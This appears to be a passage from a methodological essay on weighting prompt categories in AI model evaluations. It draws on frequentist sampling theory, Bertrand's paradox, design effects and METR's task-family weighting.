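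The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes two versions of the problem. The metaphysical one arises for anyone who thinks that each event has a single true probability, because there are many frequencies to choose from. Von Mises answered that single events have no probability and only series do. An evaluator loses little by accepting this, because whoever decides whether to release a model wants its failure rate over many requests and has no use for the probability that this engineer would ask about this worm.

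The other version is the practical question of which class a person should use. Reichenbach's advice was to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the engineer's request, that might be Canadian users of the security product. But narrow classes contain few cases. If 0.2 percent of requests in this class are about weapons, a log of 500 requests has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Someone has to decide when the statistics are no longer reliable, and they can't settle that by counting.

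There may also be logs for the country and logs for the product but none that combine the two. Cybersecurity's share is 1.9 percent in the country's logs and 39.8 percent in the product's, and these two figures don't determine its share among Canadian users of the product. Reichenbach's advice also suits someone predicting a single event better than it suits a developer, who is releasing a model to everyone and so has good reason to look at the broadest class.

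Höltgen thinks the reference class problem isn't really a problem. In Höltgen's account, probabilities are predictions, and a set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur:

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

where *yᵢ* is 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose we give each of next month's million requests a 1.9 percent probability of being about cybersecurity. These predictions are calibrated on the whole million if 19,000 turn out to be. They may still be badly wrong about the 10,000 requests sent through the security product, where they lead us to expect 190 and the true number is 3,980. Höltgen's advice is to pick a method that promises to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

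This ends the search for the one correct class, but a strict frequentist may not like that the weights now depend partly on what the tester cares about. Höltgen accepts this dependence and denies that there are any true probabilities to find. Frequentists who want to keep objective probabilities can reply that the frequency within each class is still a fact, whatever anyone's reasons for being interested in that class. In practice, both positions lead a tester to name a population and then measure it.

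Software engineers have worked this way for a long time. When a customer checks whether delivered software is reliable enough, Musa and Ackerman recommend drawing test runs at random from a profile that customer and supplier have agreed on. With Gans's scores for several settings, not everyone has to agree, because each buyer can look at the setting closest to their own. This works well for a buyer choosing a model for one purpose, but it helps less when a developer has to make a single decision for all users and the scores favor different choices.

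Next year's requests are also a problem, because nobody can count them yet. Venn conceded that the proportions in a series eventually shift, especially in human affairs, and thought that only games of chance were stable enough for rigorous inferences. Höltgen shows that if predictions are off by an average of 20 percentage points across a population, fewer than 0.4 percent of the possible samples of 500 would make the error look smaller than 5 points. A good record on a large sample is therefore evidence that a method works, provided the new cases come from the same population. The sample can't establish whether next year's users will resemble this year's, so that remains a judgment about people and products.

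Old logs can still be much better than none. In the table, using this year's shares to predict model 1's failure rate next year would give 0.29 percent, and equal weights would give 6.5 percent. The actual rate is 0.81 percent. However, this year's shares would rank the two models in the wrong order, while equal weights would happen to rank them correctly.

The reference class problem does not justify the principle of indifference. Each row of the table gives the failure rate for some group of users, while a mix with one quarter weapons requests describes no group that an ordinary assistant is likely to serve. But frequentists must give up the claim that measurement alone determines the weights. Suppose a developer can offer only one model to both the public and the security company. The developer can calculate from the logs how often each model would fail each group. Pooling this year's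 requests and counting each one once favors model 1, because the public sends far more of them, but this method treats every request as equally important, a decision that frequencies cannot justify.

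## Equal weights as the tester's choice

On the third view, if measurement cannot settle how much each request matters, the tester has to choose the weights. The tester can defend equal weights without claiming ignorance about users or studying their logs, by appealing to a random draw, to caution, or to a judgment that certain harms matter equally. The first two reasons mostly concern how many prompts of each kind to draw, and only the judgment about harms directly concerns how much each result should count.

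### Random selection from a pool

In 1925, according to the statistician Ken Brewer, the International Statistical Institute accepted both random sampling and purposive selection, which means picking groups that seem to mirror the whole population. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that the two methods were not equally good. His main example was a sample that the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had taken from the 1921 census. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of a few known characteristics, such as the birth rate, matched the national ones. Their estimates of other quantities were reliable only if those quantities had a straight-line relation to the known characteristics. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate in the districts and found that the relation was far from a straight line.

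A random draw needs no such assumption. If a tester draws *n* prompts from a pool of *N*, each with the same chance n/N, the expected value of the sample's failure rate is

(1/n) Σ (n/N) f = (1/N) Σ f

which is the failure rate of the whole pool. This holds wherever the failures lie in the pool and whatever the tester believes about them. The equal chances are a known symmetry, because the tester produced them with a random number generator. They also justify counting each drawn prompt once, since each one stands for the same number of prompts in the pool.

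The argument applies only within a given pool and gives no reason to choose one pool over another. Suppose one pool has 2,500 prompts in each of the running example's four categories, and another has 7,000 everyday prompts and 1,000 in each of the other three categories. For model 1, a random draw from the first pool gives an unbiased estimate of 6.5 percent, and a random draw from the second gives an unbiased estimate of 2.7 percent.

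Arthur Bowley, one of the first statisticians to use sampling in practice, stressed the need for a complete frame (a list of everything that could be sampled) as well as equal chances of selection, according to the review *Sample survey theory and methods*. Bowley could get a roughly complete frame from a list of the houses in a town, but nobody has a list of the prompts that users might send. The nearest thing is a log of past requests, and a tester who samples from it at random is already using the frequentist's weights.

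### Caution when usage is unknown

The minimax criterion, which recommends the option whose worst possible result is least bad, also supports random selection. In *A Minimax Approach to Randomization and Estimation in Survey Sampling*, Stenger (1979) applied it to estimating a population average when one knows only the units' labels. Among linear estimates, the criterion leads to simple random sampling and the unweighted sample average.

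Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, cover units whose results may lie within different known limits. Let *r* be half the distance between a unit's limits and π its chance of selection. For any unbiased estimate of the total, the largest possible expected squared error is at least

Σ r² (1 − π)/π

The tester minimizes this for a given expected sample size by setting the chances in proportion to *r*, up to a maximum of 1. A pass-or-fail result always lies between 0 and 1, so every prompt has the same *r* and should have the same chance. Favoring some prompts would lower the chances of the others, and the error this added would outweigh the gain.

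This is still an argument about the pool's own average. A tester who doesn't know the usage shares can be cautious about them too. Suppose the tester draws nᵢ prompts from category *i*, and someone will later combine the category failure rates using shares Pᵢ that nobody knows yet. The variance of the result will be

Σ Pᵢ² fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/nᵢ

The product f(1 − f) is never more than 1/4, so the variance is at most ¼ Σ Pᵢ²/nᵢ. This bound is largest when every request falls in the category with the smallest sample, where it equals 1/(4 × the smallest nᵢ). With n prompts and k categories, the smallest sample cannot be larger than n/k, so equal sample sizes give the lowest maximum, k/(4n).

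If a tester splits 1,000 prompts equally among four categories, the standard error will be at most 3.2 percentage points, whatever the usage shares and failure rates are. A tester who had guessed the shares in the running example and drawn prompts in proportion would have only one weapons prompt. If all the requests then turned out to be about weapons, the standard error could be as high as 50 points. Equal sizes are a sensible precaution when several buyers with different mixes of requests will use the test.

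But this is an argument for drawing test cases equally, and whoever uses the results still has to weight them. Suppose the shares never become known and the tester must publish one number. Model 1's failure rate in use could then be anything from 0.1 to 20 percent. Publishing the midpoint, about 10 percent, keeps the largest possible error to about 10 points, while the equal-weight score of 6.5 percent could be wrong by 13.5. A tester who wants to limit the largest possible error therefore has no reason to publish the equal-weight average.

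Caution about only the failure rates doesn't lead to equal sample sizes either. If the tester knows the usage shares, ¼ Σ Pᵢ²/nᵢ is smallest when the sample sizes are proportional to those shares. Neyman also recommended proportional samples for surveys in which nobody knows beforehand how much the results vary within each group.

Equal sizes do better by a different standard. Ho, Owen and Pan (2025), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable*, study estimates that combine several scenarios with known weights and unknown variances. They find that equal or nearly equal samples are minimax when they judge each split by how much worse it is than a better one. If results in the running example varied only in the weapons category, the best split would put all 1,000 prompts there. An equal split would have 4 times the variance of that split, and a proportional split would have 1,000 times.

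Weapons requests have a usage weight of 0.1 percent, so even with one weapons prompt, the standard error of the usage-weighted rate would be no more than 0.05 percentage points. A tester who only wants that rate has little reason to worry about such a small error, even if it is much larger than the smallest possible error.

### What equal sampling costs

Stratified sampling means drawing a fixed number of prompts from each category and then combining the category results with chosen weights. Neyman worked out the most precise way to divide the sample. The number of prompts in each category should be proportional to

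Pᵢ × √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))

where the square root is the standard deviation of a single result. Categories get more prompts if they are common or if their results vary a lot. For model 1 the standard deviations run from 3.2 points for everyday requests to 40 for weapons. With 1,000 prompts the rule gives 695 everyday, 194 medical, 101 cybersecurity and 10 weapons prompts.

The table compares this with two simpler splits. The figures in the last three columns are standard errors in percentage points for model 1.

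| Split | Everyday / medical / cybersecurity / weapons | Usage-weighted rate (0.29%) | Equal-weight score (6.5%) | Weapons failure rate (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to usage | 900 / 80 / 19 / 1 | 0.17 | 10.1 | 40 |
| Equal | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| Neyman's | 695 / 194 / 101 / 10 | 0.13 | 3.2 | 12.6 |

Equal sampling loses little precision here. A tester would need about 1,290 equally sampled prompts to estimate the usage-weighted rate as precisely as 1,000 proportionally sampled ones. But equal sampling also gives a usable failure rate for weapons, which one prompt cannot provide and ten can provide only roughly.

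The small loss of precision depends on where the model fails, however. Model 2 fails more often on everyday requests, which make up 90 percent of use but get only a quarter of the prompts in an equal split. The standard error of its usage-weighted rate is 0.40 points with equal samples and 0.24 with proportional ones, so an equal split would need almost three times as many prompts to match the proportional test's precision. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) warns that, in general, equal allocation can be less precise than a simple random sample. In that paper's experiments, however, equal allocation worked fairly well with a variety of ways of forming the groups.

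To use Neyman's split, the tester needs to know roughly how often the model fails before testing it. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than proportional sampling. For example, a tester who used model 1's ideal split on model 2 would get a standard error of 0.25 points, compared with 0.24 under proportional sampling. The tester can instead learn the failure rates during testing. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that adjusts the split during sampling. The paper also notes that evaluators of machine-learning systems face the same problem.

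Knowing about one weak spot can still help a great deal. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency's suppliers, imagine a program that fails only on one kind of input. That kind makes up 1 percent of use, and the program fails on a tenth of it. A proportional test of 1,000 runs includes ten such inputs. It has a 35 percent chance of showing no failures and a 26 percent chance of showing two or more, although the expected number is one. If the tester runs 100 of these inputs instead, the chance of seeing between 6 and 15 failures is 90 percent, and weighting the result by 1 percent gives a much steadier estimate of the program's failure rate. They add that such adjustments usually rest on hunches about where software fails, and that a wrong hunch can do more harm than good.

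### Basu's elephants

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is the sum of the results, each weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. It is right on average over many repetitions. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, told a story to show that being right on average is not enough.

A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants and has time to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that an elephant called Sambo had the average weight, and the trainer thinks this is still true. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this estimate is biased, so they agree on a random draw in which Sambo has a chance of 99/100 and each of the others 1/4900. They draw Sambo. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the whole herd is then 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been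 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose Sambo weighs 5 tonnes and the herd 250. Drawing Sambo gives an estimate of 5.05 tonnes, while drawing a 7-tonne Jumbo gives more than 30,000. The errors cancel out over many repetitions, but no single draw gives an estimate near 250. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) makes this point by plotting every possible estimate.

Evaluators can produce equally absurd numbers. Suppose a tester picks a category at random for each of four prompts and happens to get three everyday prompts and one medical one. The P/Q multipliers are 3.6 and 0.32. If the model fails on all four, the corrected failure rate is

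(3 × 3.6 + 0.32)/4 = 2.78

or 278 percent. The tester can avoid this by dividing by the sum of the multipliers, which gives 100 percent, or by fixing the number of prompts from each category in advance, as in stratified sampling.

The problem also arises in less contrived tests. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate a model's score on a benchmark while grading only some of its answers. They first ran a smaller model on every question to predict which ones would be hard for the larger model. They then adapted an existing method that samples each question with its own probability and weights the answers afterward to correct for this. When the smaller model wrongly marked a question as easy, that question was rarely sampled but got a huge weight when it was. On all four benchmarks, this method did no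 better than drawing questions uniformly at random.

Their own method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the small model's answers to each question disagree, and weights each group's average by the group's size. It allocates the sample among the groups using a version of Neyman's rule that adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. A standard deviation for right-or-wrong answers cannot exceed 0.5, so no group is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, which limits the effect of a wrong prediction by the small model. With this limit and 70 graded answers, the squared error was up to 28 percent lower than with uniform sampling.

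Basu criticized an estimate that ignored known information. The owner had a record of every elephant's weight, and the statistician used none of it. Aronow and Lopatto's estimate starts from what is known about each unit and uses the sample only to correct it. Suppose the old records put the herd of 50 at 250 tonnes, and each elephant's weight could have changed by as much as any other's. Their method then gives each elephant a 1/50 chance of being picked. If Jumbo is picked and has gained 0.1 tonnes, the estimate is 250 + 50 × 0.1 = 255 tonnes. Equal chances work well here because the possible change in weight is the same for every elephant, even though the weights themselves differ.

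### Equal importance and severity

Neither random selection nor caution determines the weights, but an evaluator can set them by a value judgment, for example that everyday errors, bad medical advice, help with hacking and help with weapons are equally important problems. The weights then don't reflect how often each problem occurs, so usage logs cannot be evidence against them.

Testers can still use logs to see what the judgment implies. With equal category weights, lowering the everyday failure rate by one percentage point improves the score as much as lowering the weapons rate by one percentage point. In a million requests, the first change prevents 9,000 failures and the second prevents 10. If the score is meant to track total harm, equal weights imply that one weapons failure is 900 times as bad as an everyday one. They also imply that a cybersecurity failure is 47 times as bad as an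 everyday one, and a medical failure 11 times.

These ratios come from the usage shares rather than from any study of harm. If weapons requests became twice as common, the implied harm of each weapons failure would halve, even though each failure would be as harmful as before. An evaluator could still accept the ratios, since a dangerous answer about a nerve agent may well be more than 900 times as bad as a wrong cooking time.

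A tester can defend equal weights when the score is not meant to measure total harm. A regulator with four separate legal duties, or a company that has promised to meet four policies, may want to know how well the model does on each without letting the one that comes up most often dominate the score. Equal weights suit that aim well. They are harder to defend when someone uses the score to decide which model will do less harm.

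For that decision the natural rival is severity weights. The evaluator judges how bad a failure of each kind is, calls this *s*, and computes

Σ P × s × f

If medical and cybersecurity failures count the same as everyday ones, model 2 does less harm than model 1 when a weapons failure counts more than about 30 times as much as an everyday failure. An evaluator who can't tell whether the right number is 100 or 10,000 can still choose model 2. The threshold also depends on the usage shares. If weapons requests were a fifth as common, it would be about 150.

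Severity can also guide the sampling. Under Aronow and Lopatto's rule, a prompt should have ten times the chance of selection of an otherwise similar prompt if a failure on it would count ten times as much. Strigini and Littlewood also recommend more tests where failures are critical, such as the phase of a space mission in which a wrong maneuver is irreversible. But they would set a stricter reliability requirement for that phase, which would take more tests to demonstrate. An evaluator who did the same for weapons requests would set a separate maximum failure rate for them, so that good results on recipes could not offset bad results on nerve agents.

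## Whether equal weights survive a different division of the cases

The arguments for equal weights so far have taken a list of categories as given. The invented assistant has four, but nothing about its users requires that number. One tester might divide weapons requests into chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, and another might divide everyday requests into ten kinds, such as emails, recipes and travel plans. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model fails equally often on every part of a split category. The table gives the equal-weight scores.

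| Division | Number of categories | Combined weight of weapons | Model 1 score | Model 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 4 | 25% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Weapons split into five | 8 | 62.5% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Everyday split into ten | 13 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Everyday split into forty | 43 | 2.3% | 0.70% | 0.77% |

Each model behaves the same way in every row. Splitting a category into *m* parts gives it *m* shares of the total weight instead of one. Model 1's score therefore doubles when the tester splits weapons and falls by two thirds when the tester splits everyday requests into ten. The ranking of the two models reverses once there are 33 or more everyday categories.

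A tester who splits categories finely enough can use equal weights to reproduce any other set of weights. For example, if the tester divides everyday requests into 900 categories, medical requests into 80 and cybersecurity requests into 19, and keeps weapons requests as one category, equal weights over the 1,000 categories match the usage shares exactly and model 1 scores 0.29 percent. Until someone gives a reason for dividing the requests in a particular way, a tester who weights categories equally can therefore give model 1 almost any score between 0.1 and 20 percent.

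### Random chords and iron cubes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised this problem in a textbook of the late 1880s. Someone draws a chord at random across a circle. How probable is it that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If the circle has a radius of 1, the chord is longer whenever it passes within 1/2 of the center. We can treat the chords alike in at least three ways:

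1. Fix one end of the chord and treat every angle between the chord and the tangent there as equally probable. The angle can be anything from 0 to 90 degrees, and the chord is longer if it is above 60. The answer is 1/3.
2. Treat every distance between the chord and the center as equally probable. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the chord is longer if it is below 1/2. The answer is 1/2.
3. Treat every position of the chord's midpoint as equally probable. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls in an inner circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

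The same chords count as longer under all three methods. A chord that makes an angle of 60 degrees is also at a distance of 1/2, with its midpoint on the edge of the inner circle. But chords spaced evenly by angle are spaced unevenly by distance, and vice versa. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, because "at random" does not specify how to choose among infinitely many cases.

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimeters, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimeter or less. If all lengths are equally probable, it is 1/2. A cube with a 1-centimeter edge has a face area of 1 square centimeter, and the areas go up to 4, so the probability is 1/4 if all areas are equally probable. It is 1/8 if all volumes are equally probable, because the volumes go up to 8 cubic centimeters.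 A person who knows only the upper limit has no reason to prefer one of these answers.

Replacing indifference with maximum entropy doesn't help. Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that it handles the chords no better and creates a further paradox. With prompts, the distribution with the highest entropy gives weapons a probability of 1/4 when there are four categories and 1/43 when there are 43.

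### Looking for the right division

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that Bertrand's question has a single answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so rotating, resizing or moving the circle shouldn't change the answer. Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. Two people who have drawn slightly different circles see the same straws, and they should reach the same answer.

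Rotation implies that the density of midpoints depends only on their distance *r* from the center. Adding the requirement about size still leaves a whole family of densities, for which the answer is (1/2)^q with any positive *q*. Bertrand's second answer has *q* = 1 and the third has *q* = 2. The requirement about position then forces *q* to be 1. For a circle of radius *R*, the density is 1/(2πRr), and the probability of a longer chord is

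∫ from 0 to 2π ∫ from 0 to R/2 of [1/(2πRr)] r dr dθ = 1/2

Jaynes also threw real straws at a circle on the floor, and the results were consistent with this distribution.

Critics reply that Jaynes changed the question. Shackel (2007) points out in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the requirement about position makes sense for straws because one straw can cross many circles, which ties the chords of one circle to those of another. Bertrand asked only about a chord of a circle, not about lines that extend beyond it. Drory (2015) argues that the same three requirements lead to Bertrand's other answers under different procedures. If we throw darts at the circle and make each landing point the midpoint of a chord, the answer is 1/4. If we spin a pointer to choose one end of the chord and spin again to choose its direction, the answer is 1/3. On this view, invariance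 gives a definite answer only when we already know the process that produces the chords.

A similar method partly works for the cubes. If the edges run from 1 to 4 centimeters and we spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the length, an edge of at most 2 centimeters has a probability of log 2 / log 4 = 1/2. Doing the same with areas gives log 4 / log 16, and with volumes log 8 / log 64, which are also 1/2. But van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, so the logarithm of the length has no lower limit, and probabilities spread evenly over it can't add up to 1.

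Another approach is to argue that one division is more natural than the rest. In manuscripts from 1915 and 1917, the philosopher Franz Brentano favored Bertrand's third answer because almost every point inside a circle is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so counting points seems to count each chord once. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, objects that all the diameters share one midpoint, so this method treats infinitely many chords as a single point. Brentano also proposed a correction that changes the answer of 1/2 to 1/4, but when Shackel applies it to the angles, it gives a fourth answer, 1/7.

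The natural way to measure a cube depends on how it is made. A factory that saws iron bars controls the length, while one that pours measured amounts of iron into molds controls the volume. The person in the example doesn't know the process, so they can't assume that length is the natural measure.

One could also say that Bertrand asked several questions at once, each with its own answer. Van Fraassen objected that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply a distribution when nobody has told us which quantity to treat as uniformly distributed. A tester who has been told which quantity the weights should be equal over has received information that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

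Giving the methods equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, but adding a fourth method changes the average. Similarly, Model 1's average score over the first three rows of the table above is 7.3 percent, but it falls to 5.6 percent if we include the fourth row.

Philosophers draw different lessons from Bertrand's paradox. Shackel's 2007 paper, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, concluded that the paradox still refutes the principle as a general rule. Shackel's 2024 book of the same title proposes a more general principle that restricts the cases in which indifference applies. Indifference would still apply to examples such as a shuffled pack of cards, where it is hard to reject. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, take the paradox to prove that probabilities may change when we relabel the events.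 This is tolerable as mathematics but a serious problem for evaluators, who relabel the same prompts whenever they adopt new categories.

### Prompts have no natural unit

Topics fail Keynes's test that alternatives must not split into more of the same kind. Weapons requests, for example, divide into chemical and biological ones, and the chemical ones divide into requests about nerve agents and requests about blister agents. A tester might try to avoid this by treating each prompt as an alternative, since a prompt seems indivisible.

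But anyone can multiply prompts by filling in a template. A sentence with a blank for a toxin's name yields 1,000 prompts when 10 toxins are combined with 20 phrasings and 5 languages. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts in each of the four categories and asks a language model to write nine paraphrases of each weapons prompt. The pool now has 1,300 prompts, 1,000 of them about weapons. If the paraphrases fail as often as the originals, model 1's plain average rises from 6.5 to 15.9 percent, even though the tester has not thought of any new requests.

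The tester could remove near-duplicates, but would then have to decide how similar two prompts may be. A strict rule would merge all questions about making nerve agents, while a loose one would remove only copies with different punctuation. Each rule divides the cases differently. Giving every possible text equal weight doesn't help either, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish.

Developers' usage policies go into more detail where the rules are complicated. A policy might have separate headings for pathogens, toxins and radioactive material, and none for help with email. If those headings were used as the categories and weighted equally, a subject's total weight would depend on how much explaining its rules needed, which has little to do with how often requests occur or how much harm a failure does.

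### Why near-duplicates are not separate evidence

Paraphrases also make a test look more precise than it is. If a model refuses one question about a toxin, it will probably refuse a paraphrase of that question, so the second result adds little information.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. Suppose that prompts come in clusters of *m* similar ones, that each result has variance *v*, and that any two results in a cluster have correlation *r*. The variance of the cluster's average is

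v × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

With independent results it would be v/m, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. That factor is the design effect. A test of *n* prompts in such clusters is as precise as a test of

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts.

For example, a tester might turn 100 questions about weapons into 1,000 prompts by writing each question in ten ways. If the correlation between results on versions of the same question is 0.5, the 1,000 prompts give as much information as 182 independent ones. If it is 0.9, they give as much as 110, and if the ten versions always succeed or fail together, as much as 100. Model 1 fails on 20 percent of weapons prompts, so a tester who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would report a standard error of 1.3 percentage points instead of the correct 3.0.

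Adding more paraphrases doesn't solve the problem. As the number of versions grows, the equivalent number of independent prompts approaches the number of original questions divided by the correlation *r*. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5, even a million versions are equivalent to fewer than 200 independent prompts.

Evaluators can use the design effect to decide whether two prompts count as one case or two, by running both and measuring how often the results agree. The answer may differ between models, since a model with erratic safeguards could refuse one wording and comply with another. The paraphrases then provide separate evidence about that model, but only on the questions the tester thought of.

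### METR's families of tasks

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had to choose weights for a real test of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human professionals on a set of software tasks and fitted a curve relating each AI model's success rate to task length. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which this curve passes through 50 percent.

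Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families. The current version has 228 tasks in 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. The reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) sets out three ways to weight the tasks.

| Weighting | Weight of a task in a family of n | Total weight of a family of 16, if a single-task family has 1 | What the average describes |
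|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-task | 1 | 16 | A task picked at random |
| Equal-family | 1/n | 1 | A family picked at random |
| Square-root-family | 1/√n | 4 | Something in between |

METR uses the square root. Kwa and colleagues chose it to reduce the influence of large families, and the design effect provides a more exact argument for a compromise. If every family has the same expected success rate, the most precise average gives a family of *m* tasks a weight proportional to

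m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

This is *m* if there is no correlation, which amounts to equal-task weights, and 1 if the correlation is perfect, which amounts to equal-family weights. It equals the square root of *m* for a family of 16 if the correlation is 0.2, and for a family of 4 if the correlation is 1/3. But this argument is about precision. If large families are systematically easier or harder than small ones, the weights also change which population the average describes, and METR can't use the correlation to choose that population.

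In practice the choice has mattered little. In a March 2026 note, METR found that dropping the square-root weights changed time horizons by less than 10 percent. The effect was somewhat larger in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which used a rougher method based only on overall success rates. Its results were usually within 25 percent of the original ones, and the weighting probably accounted for most of the gap. Kwa and colleagues also tried equal-task and equal-family weights and reported that their findings were largely robust.

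Nguyen and Fithian also used the three weightings to judge how well several statistical models predict success on tasks that the models weren't fitted to. Their two new models beat the baseline under every weighting. The baseline, a version of METR's method that gives the curves for all AI models the same slope, beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. The exception was one of the measures with equal-task weights. So the weighting affected one of many comparisons, and it was between two close variants.

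Changes to the set of tasks have had much larger effects. METR reports that a model's measured time horizon often shifts by a factor of two in either direction depending on which tasks happen to be in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on this measure in March 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Other models' horizons mostly changed by 5 to 10 percent.

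Leaving out a task is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The square root changes a family's influence gradually, and family size probably has little to do with whether a model does better than a task's length would suggest. The public tasks were unusual in that respect for Opus 4.6. Both cases fit the covariance formula, in which weights matter only when they are correlated with results. METR's experience is therefore reassuring about the square root applied to METR's list of families, but not about a different list.

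METR does account for the families in its error bars. It repeatedly draws a random set of families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. This keeps 20 similar tasks from being counted as 20 independent ones. Repeated attempts at the same task are also highly correlated. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, if success depended only on a task's length and on chance, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60 percent of the time. The observed figure was 83 percent.

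### Similar topics and similar failures

Evaluators usually divide prompts by topic, but the prompts a model fails may not share a topic. In the 2024 Microsoft study that reweighted four benchmarks at random, Ailem and colleagues also examined why models tended to pass or fail certain prompts together. On the news summarization benchmark, similar subject matter partly explained this. On ANLI, the inference benchmark, prompts tended to have similar results if people had given similar reasons for why a model got them wrong, such as that it couldn't add up two sets of losses, but not if the prompts were just worded similarly.

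Dividing the cases by topic would scatter these arithmetic problems across business, sports and history, while dividing them by type of reasoning would group them together and give them a single share of the weight. Both divisions are sensible, but they would produce different scores for a model that is bad at arithmetic. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. Random weights changed scores by at most 3 percent on the summarization benchmark and by up to 10 percent on the other three.

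Giving more weight to variety, for example by removing near-duplicates to get a fairer sample, may also make a test harder. Ailem and colleagues built a version of ANLI by repeatedly adding the prompt least similar to those already chosen. Every model scored only about 50 percent on the first 400 prompts, which suggests that the most distinctive prompts were also the hardest.

Instead of looking for the right weights, an evaluator can report how much they might matter. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. For each part *i*, let *a* be the model's accuracy and *w* the part's share of the questions, and let μ be the model's overall accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

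Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −(1/log k) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The first step gives each part a score near 1 if its accuracy is close to the overall accuracy and near 0 if it is far from it. The number *b*, which depends on how much accuracy typically varies between the parts, determines what counts as far. The second step turns the scores into shares, and the third computes the entropy of those shares, scaled to a maximum of 1. A benchmark with equally large parts and the same accuracy on each has a HARMONY of 1.

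Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while physics, chemistry and geography are underrepresented. They also removed questions very similar to others, taking more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy stayed about the same on the benchmarks that started with high HARMONY and changed significantly on the others. This supports their recommendation to publish HARMONY beside the average, because a low value indicates that the average depends heavily on the mix of questions.

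However, HARMONY itself also depends on the division. It is 0.36 for model 1 with four equally large categories. It drops to 0.003 if the tester splits the everyday category into ten smaller ones without changing any prompts, mainly because most categories then have identical accuracy, which makes *b* smaller and the remaining differences look very large.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid arbitrary splits of this kind by letting an algorithm form the groups. It puts two questions together when a model's probabilities for the possible answers are similar on both, then picks the number of groups, from 2 to 20, that makes the groups most distinct. In tests on artificial mixtures of known subjects, the resulting values closely tracked the correct ones. But because the groups come from each model's own predictions, two models can divide the same benchmark differently. The method is therefore acceptable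 for checking whether one model's average hides weak spots, but less suitable for choosing weights, since two models' scores are hard to compare if each has its own categories.

### Which weights survive a new division

Usage weights have an advantage that equal weights lack. If weapons requests make up 0.1 percent of use and a tester splits them into five kinds, the five shares must still add up to 0.1 percent. For any category with share *P* and failure rate *f*, split into parts *j*,

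Σ Pⱼfⱼ = P × f

because *f* is the average of the parts' failure rates, weighted by how common they are. Model 1's usage-weighted score is 0.29 percent with 4 categories, with 43 or with 1,000. Frequentists can dispose of Bertrand's puzzle in the same way. Shackel mentions birds that fly over a round flower bed, each crossing it along a chord. Someone who watches enough birds can count how many of the chords are longer, without choosing between angles and distances.

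A tester who draws requests at random from a complete log and counts each one once doesn't need categories. But many tests use prompts that someone wrote, which the tester then has to match to real requests. This usually means sorting both into categories and assuming that, within each category, the model fails as often on the written prompts as on the real requests.

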